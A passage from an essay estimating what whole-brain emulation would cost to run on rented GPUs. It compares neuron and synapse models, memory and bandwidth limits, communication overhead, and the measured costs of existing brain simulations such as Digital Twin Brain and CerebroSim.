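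The accuracy figures measure how closely the network matched a model of a rat neuron, not how closely that model matches a living cell. A network can also have a high AUC and still make many mistakes, because spikes are rare. In the integrate-and-fire test, the researchers accepted false alarms in 0.2% of milliseconds. For a neuron that fires once a second, that would add two false spikes for every real one, though some of them may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

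Human neurons may be harder to imitate. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, published the trained networks behind a study of human cortical neurons, which turns this kind of test into a score. They train the same three-layer network on each of 24 neuron models and calculate

score = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The paper scores each neuron's complexity by how badly a fixed network predicts it. A neuron predicted with an AUC of 0.999 scores 0, and one predicted with an AUC of 0.9 scores 1. The paper concludes that the shape of the dendrites and the nonlinear behaviour of the synapses both make human neurons more complex. The score only ranks neurons by how badly that network predicts them, so it can't be converted into FLOP/s.

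### Learning, neuromodulators and glia

Neither of Zanichelli and colleagues' reference models can form a lasting memory, because neither includes long-term changes in the synapses. According to the 2026 essay, a model like this might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't adapt or learn. Even Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus, could learn new physical skills.

The cost of adding learning depends on how often the program updates each synapse. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed, so the program only needs to compute updates when a neuron spikes. At 100 operations per event and one event per synapse per second, 170 trillion synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about $500 an hour. That is tiny compared with $420,000, but about 30 times the column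 sum.

In other theories, learning depends on the calcium concentration at each synapse, which changes continuously. Tracking it at every tick would roughly double the work per synapse and add about $410,000 an hour. The essay suggests that 100 updates a second might be enough, which would reduce the extra cost to about $4,100 an hour. Slower processes, such as the growth of new synapses, take minutes or days. Simulating them with ten operations per synapse each second would add about $50 an hour.

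The same reasoning applies to neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that spread through brain tissue and change how neurons respond. They act on many cells at once and mostly work slowly. If a simulation tracked five of them for every neuron, updating each one ten times a second with ten operations per update, the whole brain would need less than one reference card.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as its neurons. They supply neurons with nutrients and clear away used neurotransmitter, and some also respond to neural activity with calcium signals that last for seconds. Updating every glial cell ten times a second, at 1,000 operations per update, would cost about $25 an hour. If each glial cell instead needed as much computing as a five-segment neuron, the cost would be about $8,900 an hour.

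These are guesses, because nobody knows the rules well enough to write the programs. The 2026 essay argues that the rules for learning are sensitive to molecular detail, since benzodiazepines impair memory and a change to one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects how people think. A program with slightly wrong rules might be cheap to run but gradually become unlike the person it was meant to copy, much as a drug can change someone's personality.

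Wang and Aimone (*On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, 2024) think that learning and dendrites could eventually make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses, though they say they can only speculate about how fast the computation would grow. In the detailed model, neurons already take more computation than synapses when synapse updates are event-driven.

### Why Carlsmith thinks most of this can go

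Carlsmith gets his range mainly by estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance on tasks. In outline, he multiplies the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that arrive at synapses each second across the brain by 1 to 100 operations per spike. The column sum uses one operation per spike, the low end of that range. The upper figure of 100 allows for some processing in the dendrites and some learning.

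His case for leaving out the rest depends partly on speed. A chemical signal that takes seconds to act needs far fewer updates than a spike does, even if its chemistry is very complicated. He also cares only about task performance, so the program may be able to leave out mechanisms that keep a cell alive or make up for another mechanism's unreliability. He finds reasons to expect both higher and lower numbers, and thinks the reasons for lower ones are stronger.

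He checked the range against other methods. Scaling up from artificial systems that do part of the visual cortex's job gave weak evidence that the range isn't much too low. The brain's energy supply gives a rough upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one operation for each bit the brain erases, the simulation would require at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would cost about $200 million an hour.

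Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. If it is right, though, simulating the brain's chemistry at 10²⁵ FLOP/s would take over a thousand times more operations than the brain could perform. Most of those operations would reproduce the physics of the cells, with no corresponding gain in what the brain can do.

Carlsmith's case relies heavily on expert opinion, which is its greatest weakness. He is a philosopher, and he says the way he found his experts probably favoured people who think the brain needs less computing. He also notes that it is easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary. A single efficient program would prove that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, but failing to find one would prove very little.

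### What the evidence supports so far

The case against Dettmers's figure has become stronger since 2015. He thought it arrogant to expect to match the brain with much less computing than it uses. The 2026 essay estimates that one copy of a leading language model runs on 8 to 16 H100s. Sixteen of them supply about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in half-precision matrix arithmetic, roughly 70,000 times less than Dettmers's lower bound. Such models already do a good deal of skilled intellectual work. This makes it hard to believe that intelligence depends on computing everything inside every neuron, though it doesn't tell us what an emulation would need.

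Dettmers also argued that evolution would have removed anything wasteful, because brains use so much energy. But evolution could only work with cells. A protein cascade may be the most energy-efficient way for a cell to record that it was active ten minutes ago, while a computer can do the same by storing one number. Dettmers accepts that an aeroplane doesn't need feathers, but asks how to decide which biological details can be left out. That is a fair question, and people building emulations have to answer it by experiment.

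Sandberg and Bostrom propose a sensible standard for such experiments, that a simplified model is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own random variation. No simulation will match a brain spike for spike for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. But real brains are noisy and still work, so a модel can leave out any molecule whose effects are lost in that noise.

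The best results so far come from fruit flies. Researchers have built a model of the adult fly's brain from its connectome, using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which leave out most of the detail inside real neurons. The model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, which suggests that some of what a brain does can be predicted without that detail. But feeding and grooming are fairly simple behaviours, and the model's synapses don't learn.

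The roundworm *C. elegans* is a less encouraging example, because scientists still can't emulate it faithfully even though it has only about 300 neurons and they have had its wiring diagram for about forty years. They lack measurements of what its neurons and synapses do. Computing power is not the obstacle, since a single modern GPU could run a detailed model. Many of the worm's neurons also send graded signals instead of spikes, so integrate-and-fire models suit them badly.

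Evidence from injuries and drugs is more mixed. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, so the brain tolerates some kinds of error very well. But ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, can cause hallucinations at low doses and unconsciousness at higher ones. An emulation without those receptors would probably go badly wrong, even if an AI with no equivalent of them could do the same tasks.

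Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording the activity, wiring and molecules of the same individual in small animals, then testing which details a model needs. In one existing benchmark, a model receives ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and must predict the next 30 seconds. If adding dendrites or neuromodulators to a model made no difference to its results on tests like this, that would be a good reason to leave them out of a model of a larger brain. But 30 seconds is too short to test most kinds of learning, and the rules of learning are the least understood.

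## What do the connections cost to store and to use?

Eight reference cards can do the arithmetic for the column sum's 105 trillion synapses, but they don't have enough memory to store them. At one byte per synapse, storage takes about 1,300 cards, which cost $2,600 an hour. At 16 bytes, it takes 21,000 cards, which cost $42,000 an hour.

The slowness of neurons doesn't reduce the storage needed. A program can skip the arithmetic for a silent synapse, but it still has to store what the synapse does, because a spike may arrive at any moment. The customer therefore pays to store every synapse all the time, even those that have been silent for hours.

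### What the bytes hold

For each synapse, a program may need to store:

- the target, which is the neuron that receives the signal
- the strength
- the delay between the spike and its arrival
- the recent state, such as how far the synapse has recovered since its last spike

The target takes up more space than one might expect. Numbering 15 billion neurons takes 34 bits, or just over four bytes. A program can save some of this by sorting each neuron's list of targets and compressing it. If a neuron picks k targets at random from N neurons, the shortest possible list needs about

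log₂(2.718 × N ÷ k) bits per target

Identifying a neuron's 7,000 targets among 15 billion neurons takes about 22 bits per connection, so one byte can't hold even the target. Real wiring is mostly local, which reduces the number of bits needed. Picking the 7,000 targets from the nearest million neurons takes fewer than nine bits each, but that still uses up the byte and leaves no room for the connection's strength.

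Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, put the typical minimum at 32 bits, or four bytes, per synapse. Working simulators can use much more. *Gaussian and exponential lateral connectivity on distributed spiking neural network simulation* (2018) describes networks with up to 11.4 million neurons and the equivalent of 30 billion synapses. The program's total allocated memory was always below 35 bytes per synapse.

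The 16-byte figure comes from the 2026 essay on whole-brain emulation. It covers a four-byte target and three other four-byte numbers. The essay doubles the figure to 32 bytes for synapses that learn, because they also need a record of recent spikes, calcium levels and changes in progress.

| Bytes per synapse | What this allows | Cards for the cortex | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a random target | 1,300 | $2,600 |
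| 4 | Knight and Nowotny's typical minimum | 5,250 | $10,500 |
| 16 | Target and some recent state | 21,000 | $42,000 |
| 32 | The same, with learning | 42,000 | $84,000 |
| 35 | Upper limit measured in the 2018 simulator | 46,000 | $92,000 |

A careful programmer could probably store each synapse that doesn't learn in well under 16 bytes. All the synapses from one neuron receive the same spikes, so if they also recover at the same rate, the program can store their recent state once for the sending neuron instead of keeping 7,000 copies. But real synapses recover at different rates, so sharing the state loses some accuracy.

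The program also needs a lookup table to identify which synapses on a card are affected by a spike arriving from another card. A table with eight bytes for each of 15 billion possible senders would take 120 GB, more than a card can hold. CerebroSim, the 2026 simulator by Feng and colleagues for a Chinese supercomputer, stores entries only for senders that have a target on the local processor. In a test on 144 machines, this cut total memory use by 35%, because most neurons have no connections to most distant parts of the brain.

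Even so, their full model, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, needs at least 4,608 machines with 576 GB of memory each. That is about 27 bytes of installed memory per synapse, though some of it may be unused. The model uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and its synapses don't learn.

### Reading the synapses in time

Whenever a spike reaches a synapse, the program has to fetch that synapse's data. At top speed, a reference card could read its entire memory about 37 times a second. If the memory is full of synapses that each receive five spikes a second, fetching their data uses 13% of that speed, or about 27% if the program also writes back each synapse's new state.

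Spikes require access to scattered memory addresses, and the 2026 essay assumes that such access reaches only 10–30% of the top speed. The 21,000 cards rented for their memory capacity may therefore have just enough bandwidth at five spikes a second, and should have plenty at one spike a second.

Ordinary server memory costs much less than GPU memory, so one might store the synapses there. The servers in the Numenta forum's plan hold about 4 TB each and cost up to $95,000. At 16 bytes per synapse, the cortex would need 420 of them, at about $900 an hour over five years, before electricity. But to keep up with five spikes a second, each server would have to read 20 TB a second, nearly seven times what a reference card can read. If it read at a tenth of the card's speed, simulating an hour of brain activity would take 67 hours and cost about $61,000. At one spike a second, the same hour would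 cost about $12,000.

### Why fast matrix hardware doesn't help much

The brain's connections could be stored as a matrix, with a row for each sending neuron, a column for each receiving neuron, and entries giving the strength of the synapse between them. AI chips are more than ten times faster at multiplying matrices than at general arithmetic, but most of the entries in this matrix would be zero because most pairs of neurons aren't connected.

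Jacob Cannell raised this objection to Steven Byrnes's claim that one gaming card would be enough. Cannell estimated that at least nine in ten possible connections are missing even within local patches of cortex, where connections are densest. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore need 10¹⁵ entries. At Cannell's rate of 100 updates a second, that takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

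The reference card's matrix units perform about 10¹⁵ half-precision operations a second, so 100 cards could do the arithmetic for $200 an hour. But the zeros must be stored too, and at one byte per entry the matrix fills 12,500 cards, which cost $25,000 an hour. The program doesn't need to store targets separately, because an entry's position shows which neurons it connects.

Matrix units would also have to read the whole matrix for each update of a single brain, which is why Cannell's own estimate depends on running 100 copies together. Reading 10¹⁵ bytes 100 times a second would take about 33,000 cards, even at full memory speed.

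In the same discussion, an engineer who works on AI chips similarly concluded that the bottleneck is memory rather than compute, though he used smaller numbers. He assumed 68 trillion synapses and found that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but storing one byte per synapse would take 68 TB of memory. He suggested 960 cards, which would cost $1,920 an hour at the reference price.

### Messages between the cards

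Cannell was much less worried about traffic between distant parts of the brain. In 2011 he assumed 20 billion cortical neurons firing about once a second, with 5% of their connections running between regions. He thought these connections would carry only about 1 GB a second with efficient coding. Elsewhere in the discussion he used 100 gigabits a second, or about 12 GB. Both figures are under 2% of the 900 GB a second that a single H100 can exchange with its neighbours.

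Cannell's argument is about regions of the brain, but a computer has to send a message whenever a connection crosses from one card to another. Dividing the cortex among 21,000 cards gives each about seven square millimetres, a patch 2.7 millimetres across. Many cortical neurons have branches two or three millimetres long, so many of the connections he counted as local would cross between cards.

Even then, the amount of data seems manageable. Suppose the program sent every spike in the cortex to every card, using five bytes to identify the neuron that fired. If each neuron fired five times a second, each card would receive 375 GB a second, and at one spike a second, 75 GB. The higher rate might be too much for the links between machines, which are slower than those between neighbouring cards. But each card would discard most of what it received, so a sensible program would send far less.

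Small messages are the harder problem. In CerebroSim's whole-brain run, the average message was 357 bytes, and each process had to communicate with about 19,000 others on average. Network links usually approach full speed only with packets of 4 to 8 KB. Feng and colleagues calculate that 357-byte messages would use about 4.4% of the bandwidth of a link that needs 8 KB packets to reach full speed.

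In their solution, machines pass messages along fixed routes, and at each stop the program bundles together the messages going to the same next stop. This made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than a standard method that sends all spikes to every process, which then filters out the ones it doesn't need.

Smaller systems have the same difficulty. *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) reports that the lists of spikes sent between GPUs were typically so short that the fixed overhead of issuing copy commands accounted for all of the time spent exchanging them. Doubling the link's bandwidth would have made almost no difference.

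Giving each card a block of neighbouring tissue reduces the number of messages between cards, but the benefit shrinks as the blocks get smaller. Halving the width of a square patch of cortex leaves a quarter of the neurons but half of the boundary, so the traffic across the boundary per neuron roughly doubles. Renting four times as many cards to run the same brain faster therefore makes communication a larger part of the work.

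### AI Impacts' price for communication

In *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), AI Impacts tried to put a price on the brain's communication without estimating its arithmetic. It used a benchmark called traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The computer builds a large random network, starts at one node, and visits all of its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on outwards. The score is the number of links it follows each second. The task needs very little arithmetic, so the score depends mainly on how quickly a machine can look things up in memory and pass them between processors.

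AI Impacts argues that communication is easier to estimate than computation. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals and are fairly easy to count, whereas nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. The estimate treats each spike at a synapse as one link followed:

- 180–320 trillion synapses × 0.1–2 spikes a second = 18–640 trillion TEPS
- 18,000–640,000 billion TEPS × $0.26 an hour per billion = about $4,700–$170,000 an hour

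The best supercomputer on the benchmark at the time reached 23 trillion TEPS, just above the low end of the brain's estimated range. AI Impacts considers the brain estimate a lower bound for a simulation that includes individual connections and spikes, because the estimate leaves out communication inside neurons.

The benchmark's networks differ from a brain in ways that partly cancel out. Their links are random, which makes them harder for a computer to follow than the brain's mostly local connections. But each node has only about 32 links, while a neuron has thousands. AI Impacts expected the difference in layout to matter little.

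The difference in size may matter more. A brain has five to nine times as many links as the largest network in the benchmark, which had about 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion links. A machine could therefore follow links as fast as a brain does but not have enough memory to store the brain's wiring.

AI Impacts also expected the price per TEPS to fall tenfold about every four years, which would bring the cost below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. After eleven years of that trend, communication would now cost $8 to $300 an hour, about 560 times less than in 2015. A reference card that reads four bytes per link at full speed can follow 750 billion links a second, which puts the price for a brain at $48 to $1,700 an hour. That is only about 100 times cheaper than in 2015, and this estimate leaves out scattered memory access and communication between cards.

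### The 2026 estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour

The 2026 essay by djbinder on the forum LessWrong estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 cards and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. According to djbinder, the ideas are the author's own, but the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices. The appendices include the derivation of the price.

It starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' more detailed model. If the program updates all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, each resource needs a very different number of cards:

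- about 209,000 for the arithmetic
- about 34,000 to store 2.7 million GB of data
- about 9 million for the memory bandwidth

Bandwidth is by far the largest requirement because the program must read 16 bytes for every synapse at every tick. Even if the program made better use of data already on the chip and needed only a tenth of the bandwidth, it would still need 900,000 cards.

Updating synapses only when spikes arrive removes most of that reading. At one spike a second and 64 bytes for each read and write, the synapses need about 11,000 TB a second of memory bandwidth, which 3,600 cards could supply at full speed. The synapses still take the same amount of space to store, so memory capacity becomes the limit.

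Adding learning roughly doubles the storage, to about 5 million GB. Storing many of the numbers at half precision reduces this to about 3.5 million GB. Two of the essay's three cases also leave out the weakest synapses.

| Case | Synapses removed | Data to store | Essay's estimate | Cards at 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | None | 3.5 million GB | 40,000 cards, $80,000 | 43,750 cards, $87,500 |
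| Central | About 43% | 2 million GB | 20,000 cards, $40,000 | 25,000 cards, $50,000 |
| Optimistic | About 71% | 1 million GB | 10,000 cards, $20,000 | 12,500 cards, $25,000 |

The percentages follow from the memory figures. The last column divides the data by the memory on a card, and the essay rounded the result down every time. Even the unrounded numbers assume that synapses fill each card, leaving no space for neurons, lookup tables or messages in transit.

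Half precision may save less than this. According to the appendix, the total is closer to 4.5 million GB if the numbers involved in learning have to stay at full precision. Without pruning, storing that much would take about 56,000 cards and cost $112,500 an hour.

The bandwidth is also tighter than the essay suggests. In all three cases, the cards have to reach about 10% of their top memory speed to keep up with real time at one spike a second, and 30% at three spikes a second. Those are the two ends of the range that the appendix gives for scattered access. The essay also says an emulation could run up to five times faster than life, but that would need about 50%, which is above the range, even at one spike a second. The lower price of $8,000 per simulated hour depends on that speed, so it looks too optimistic.

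The appendix calls the delivery of spikes between cards the biggest unknown, and allows for a two- to threefold penalty on the synapses' share of the computing. The closest real test, on about 14,000 GPUs, used much simpler neurons and ran 120 times slower than real time. The same slowdown on 20,000 cards would raise the price from $40,000 to $4.8 million per simulated hour. Judging by CerebroSim, which bundles its messages, better software should avoid much of this slowdown, but nobody has shown real-time speed at this scale.

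The estimate could also be too high, since it assumes a fairly detailed model that may include more biology than an emulation needs. But its main conclusion, that memory is likely to determine the size of the bill once a program stops updating idle synapses, doesn't depend on those details. The much simpler column sum leads to the same conclusion.

### Does the brain need all those synapses?

A budget of $100 an hour can rent 4 TB of memory, which is about a third of a bit for each synapse in the column sum. A simulation that costs tens of dollars an hour therefore can't store each synapse individually.

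Byrnes thinks such a program is possible because he estimates that an adult brain stores only about 10 GB of information. He compares synapses to the transistors in a memory chip. A chip might store each bit in three cells to guard against errors, with six transistors in each cell. Counting each transistor as one bit would then overestimate the chip's capacity 18-fold. The brain may need even more redundancy, since its synapses often fail to transmit and its neurons sometimes die.

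He also argues that most memories are dormant at any moment. For example, someone can look at a painting and not notice that it resembles a drawing they made at school until a friend reminds them. If the brain searched everything it knew several times a second, they would not need the reminder. A program might therefore need to read only a small part of its 10 GB at a time.

Cannell objected that running quickly takes extra memory, and gave the example of a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene. The network is compact, but it must use all its parameters to compute the colour of a single point. A large lookup table takes more memory but can find the answer in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain uses many synapses so that each thought takes less work.

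Byrnes compared the cortex with GPT-3. He assumed that 10% of the cortex does work similar to GPT-3's and that one thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole cortex, that thought takes 3 × 10¹² operations. He estimated that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹, a tenth as many. If the brain's extra synapses are there to save computing, they don't seem to save much.

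The comparison is rough. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so a forward pass takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations and the forward and backward passes together take about 10¹², which reduces GPT-3's advantage to about threefold. The comparison also treats one step of a language model, which produces a fragment of a word, as equal to one human thought. Still, Byrnes's argument only requires that the brain not be far more efficient than GPT-3, and the numbers give that some support.

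Another reader objected that the brain's purpose is to guide behaviour, not to recall what it has learned. Preparing information for quick use could take much more space, as an index adds to the length of a book, but nobody in the discussion could say how much more.

None of this would make it cheaper to emulate a particular person. The 2026 essay allows about 100 bits per synapse to record a person's wiring, including each synapse's type and position on the dendrite, or roughly 2 million GB in total. That is about 200,000 times Byrnes's figure of 10 GB. Compressing the record to that size would require knowing which differences between synapses matter to who the person is.

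Removing weak synapses is a more modest way to save memory. A few synapses are very strong and many are weak, so the essay suggests that a program could drop the weakest 50–90%. At 16 bytes per synapse, dropping 90% of the column sum's synapses would reduce the price of storage from $42,000 to $4,200 an hour. At four bytes per synapse, storing the remaining 10% would cost about $1,050 an hour.

According to the essay, nobody has validated this in a biophysical brain simulation. Thousands of weak inputs could together have a large effect, so dropping them might stop a neuron from firing at the right time. Engineers who prune artificial networks often retrain them afterwards to repair the damage, but retraining an emulated person might change who they are. A synapse that is weak today might also have grown stronger later.

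### Wiring that a program can regenerate

For some models, a program doesn't have to store the synapses. Modellers often don't know exactly which neurons connect, so they write a rule instead. For example, each neuron in one group might connect to a random tenth of the neurons in another, with strengths drawn from a bell curve. An ordinary simulator applies the rule once, then stores the resulting list of connections.

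In the version of their method published in 2021, Knight and Nowotny keep the rule and throw away the list. A computer's random-number generator isn't really random, because it produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. When a neuron fires, their program works in three steps:

1. It starts the generator from that neuron's seed.
2. It uses the resulting numbers to recreate the neuron's targets and the strength of each synapse.
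3. It delivers the spike and discards the list.

The next time the neuron fires, the program gets exactly the same connections. *Supercomputer in your bedroom* (Vowles, 2021) credits Eugene Izhikevich with a similar method in 2006, when computers were too slow for most people to use it.

The approach suits GPUs because it saves memory by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise often be idle. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* calls built-in memory size one of the most constraining features of GPUs.

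Knight and Nowotny tried it on an existing model of a macaque's visual cortex, in which 24.2 billion synapses connect 4.13 million neurons. Storing the synapses at four bytes each would have taken 97 GB, more than even the reference card can hold. Their program ran the model on one GPU in a desktop computer, which NVIDIA says was a Titan RTX. Each second of brain activity took 7.7 to 8.4 minutes to simulate, compared with about 12 minutes on a rack of an IBM supercomputer in 2018.

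The method solved the memory problem, but the simulation is still 460 to 500 times slower than real time. In principle, a better program could run much faster. If recreating and using a synapse takes 50 operations instead of one, the column sum's arithmetic would need 392 cards and cost $784 an hour at five spikes a second. At one spike a second, it would need 79 cards and cost $158 an hour. These prices assume the cards' peak speed and leave out the neurons, but they are far below the $10,500 it costs to store four bytes per synapse.

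CerebroSim uses the same idea on a larger machine. In the test on 144 machines, regenerating synapses reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original, and Feng and colleagues report a negligible effect on running time. The program still has to store the rules and a table of which neurons have targets on each processor.

The method works only because a short rule describes the wiring. Knight and Nowotny's program can recreate a random connection from a seed, but no seed produces the connections that a particular person has built up over 40 years. Learning changes a synapse depending on its history, so the program would have to store the result or replay that history. CerebroSim can regenerate its synapses because their strengths stay the same throughout a run.

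Models whose wiring changes therefore need a stored table. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) describes one for GeNN, the simulator that Knight and Nowotny extended. Each sending neuron has a row that lists its targets. The program adds a synapse by writing it at the end of the row, and removes one by moving the row's last synapse into the gap. Both changes are quick, but the table takes up memory for every connection.

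A hybrid program could regenerate the original random wiring and store only what learning has changed. If 1% of the column sum's synapses had changed and each change took eight bytes, the changes would fit on 105 cards, which would cost $210 an hour in total. If nearly all the synapses had changed, the program would save almost no storage. It seems unlikely that most synapses would still match a random rule in a brain that has been learning since before birth.

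## What have real brain simulations cost to run?

A laboratory in New York has simulated a small piece of mouse cortex on a commercial cloud. Simulating an hour of its activity would cost at least $1,800 at the prices the researchers planned to pay. The column sum gives a cost of about a hundredth of a cent for ten times as many neurons. Supercomputer simulations with as many neurons as a human brain have also cost far more than the estimates suggest, though for partly different reasons.

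### Ten thousand neurons on Google Cloud

The Neurosim Lab at SUNY Downstate Medical Center models the part of a mouse's cortex that controls movement. The model covers a cylinder of tissue 0.3 millimetres across and as deep as the cortex, with just over 10,000 neurons and close to 30 million synapses. The neurons are multi-compartment models. The most detailed type has more than 700 segments, according to *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex*, a later study with the same circuit.

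In a case study of the lab's work, Google Cloud reports that one simulated second took an hour on 50 cores (the separate processing units of an ordinary computer chip). The price follows from that:

- 50 cores × 1 hour = 50 core-hours per simulated second
- 50 core-hours × 3,600 seconds = 180,000 core-hours per simulated hour
- 180,000 core-hours × $0.01 = $1,800, or $9,000 at $0.05

Both prices come from a sample budget that Salvador Durá-Bernal, one of the lab's researchers, supplied for Google Cloud's guide to applying for grants. The budget has 36 million core-hours at one cent each and 1.2 million at five cents. The one-cent hours are on "preemptible" machines, which Google can take back at any moment, so a long simulation has to save its progress as it runs. These are planned prices, but Durá-Bernal had already run similar simulations on the same cloud.

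The budget also allows 96 core-hours for each simulated second of a circuit this size, which is more than the case study does, even though the budget assumes faster software. The lab had added two new types of cell by then, which may partly explain the difference. At that rate, a simulated hour costs about $3,500 on the cheap machines and $17,000 on the ordinary ones. The whole budget of $434,380 would buy about 108 hours of activity in one circuit.

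The lab ran thousands of simulations, each covering a second or two of activity, with different settings to find out which ones made the circuit behave like living tissue. This kind of work suits a cloud because the runs don't depend on one another. Durá-Bernal and Lytton (2020), in *E-CAS*, describe using up to 100,000 cores at once. Ravipati (2021), in *Exploring Clouds for Acceleration of Science*, reports that each simulation used 100 cores and that one search for good settings used 1.8 million core-hours in two weeks. At 50 core-hours per simulated second, that is enough for ten hours of activity in one circuit and would cost $18,000 on the cheapest machines.

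Running a single circuit in real time would take 180,000 cores, about 18 per neuron, even if the work divided perfectly among them, so the 100,000 cores would not have been enough.

In the later study, each simulated second took two hours on a supercomputer with 64 nodes (the separate computers that make up such a machine). This is hard to turn into a price because each simulation must have used only a small part of the machine. The researchers ran more than 100,000 simulations, which would have taken about 23 years if each had occupied the whole machine for two hours.

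### Multiplying by 150,000

With Hawkins's 150,000 columns, the cheapest figure for one circuit becomes

150,000 × $1,800 = $270 million an hour

This is only a rough estimate of the cost of simulating a detailed human cortex, and it is probably too low. The lab's cylinder covers about 0.07 square millimetres of cortex, while Hawkins's column covers one square millimetre, so 150,000 cylinders contain only 1.5 billion neurons. Matching the neocortex's 16 billion neurons would take 1.6 million cylinders and cost $2.9 billion an hour, and matching the 105 trillion synapses in the column sum would take 3.5 million cylinders and cost $6.3 billion an hour.

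The product is also the cost of simulating cylinders that aren't connected to one another. In a living mouse, this patch of cortex receives signals from the thalamus and other parts of the cortex. The model replaces these signals with about 7,000 artificial sources of spikes, according to *Modernizing the NEURON Simulator for Sustainability, Portability, and Performance*. In a simulation of the complete cortex, the signals from other parts of the cortex would come from other cylinders, and the program would have to deliver them on time.

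Better software lowers the price. The same paper tested an optimised version of the lab's simulator on a slightly larger version of the circuit (10,651 neurons and 38 million synapses). It ran 3.6 times faster than the standard version on the same cloud processors, largely because the data was arranged so that a processor could apply one instruction to several values at once. If the original 50 core-hours fell by the same factor, the circuit would cost $500 per simulated hour, and 1.6 million such circuits would cost $800 million.

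Moving the circuit to GPUs made it even faster, but not obviously cheaper. Four of Nvidia's older V100 chips ran it 21 times faster than the standard version on 80 cores, and eight ran it 30 times faster. Doubling the number of GPUs raised the speed by 43% and the cost of each simulated second by 40%, because the circuit was too small to use all eight fully. If the standard version again takes 50 core-hours per simulated second, the four-GPU version needs about 430 GPU-hours per simulated hour. That would cost $860 at the reference price of $2 an hour for an H100, though a V100 should rent for less.

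### Eighty-six billion simple neurons

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) instead simulates a whole brain's worth of very simple neurons. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide and used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each cube and how likely neurons in different cubes were to connect. The model has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses of four types. The program updated each neuron once per millisecond of brain time.

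The test ran on 14,012 GPUs. Schons described it as 120 times slower than real time, but the speed depended on how often the neurons fired.

| Average firing rate | Slowdown factor | Price at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Hz | 65 | $1.8 million |
| 15 Hz | 78.8 | $2.2 million |
| 30 Hz | 118.8 | $3.3 million |

These prices are too high, because $2 an hour is the rent for an H100 and the team used much weaker chips. Each had 16 GB of memory, 1 TB/s of bandwidth and about 9 trillion FLOP/s. About 2,800 reference cards would match the total memory of the team's 14,012 chips and rent for $5,600 an hour. They would have more arithmetic capacity than the original machine but only 60% of its memory bandwidth. The slowdown at 7 Hz would therefore be between 65-fold, if bandwidth had no effect on speed, and 108-fold, if speed depended only on bandwidth. A simulated hour would then cost $360,000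 to $610,000 at 7 Hz, and $670,000 to $1.1 million at 30 Hz.

The program also gained little from the slowness of neurons. Raising the firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes a second meant delivering over four times as many spikes, yet the running time less than doubled. A straight line through the three results suggests that simulating one second of a completely silent brain would still take a little under 50 seconds. At Lennie's rate of about one spike per second or less, the simulation would therefore run nearly 50 times slower than real time.

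Lu and colleagues say that memory and communication, rather than arithmetic, limited their simulation. In the most efficient stage of the calculation, each GPU did 150 billion operations a second, less than 2% of its peak. When delivering spikes, it did 2 to 3 billion, or about 0.03%. The size of each GPU's memory limited the number of neurons, which is why the model's cortical neurons have only 1,000 incoming synapses each, compared with 7,000 in the column sum.

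The brain's uneven wiring also slowed the simulation. Some cubes have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, so some GPUs have far more work, and the rest must wait for the slowest at every step. In one test on a smaller network, the slowest GPU took 59% longer than average to do its calculations. In another test, the team gave 15 billion neurons an artificial layout in which each cube connected with only two neighbours, and the simulation ran considerably faster. That layout is not a realistic model of a brain, so speed records from networks with similarly convenient wiring may not carry over to realistic simulations.

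Even so, the run was a large improvement on earlier ones. In the team's survey of previous work, a network of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer ran almost 2,500 times slower than real time, and a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons ran 416 times slower. A model of a cat's cerebellum, with a billion neurons, ran slightly faster than real time on 1,280 specialised processors. But a cerebellum is unusually easy to simulate because its wiring is regular and most of its neurons have few synapses.

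Wang and Aimone estimate that the Fudan run included about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing speed of an exascale machine, which performs a quintillion operations a second. They conclude that the largest computers are roughly powerful enough to include every synapse. They assume that the brain has a quadrillion synapses. If it has 100 to 170 trillion, as is more usually estimated, the model included between 28% and 48% of them, and adding the rest would make the memory bill two to four times as large.

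### CerebroSim's hundred trillion synapses

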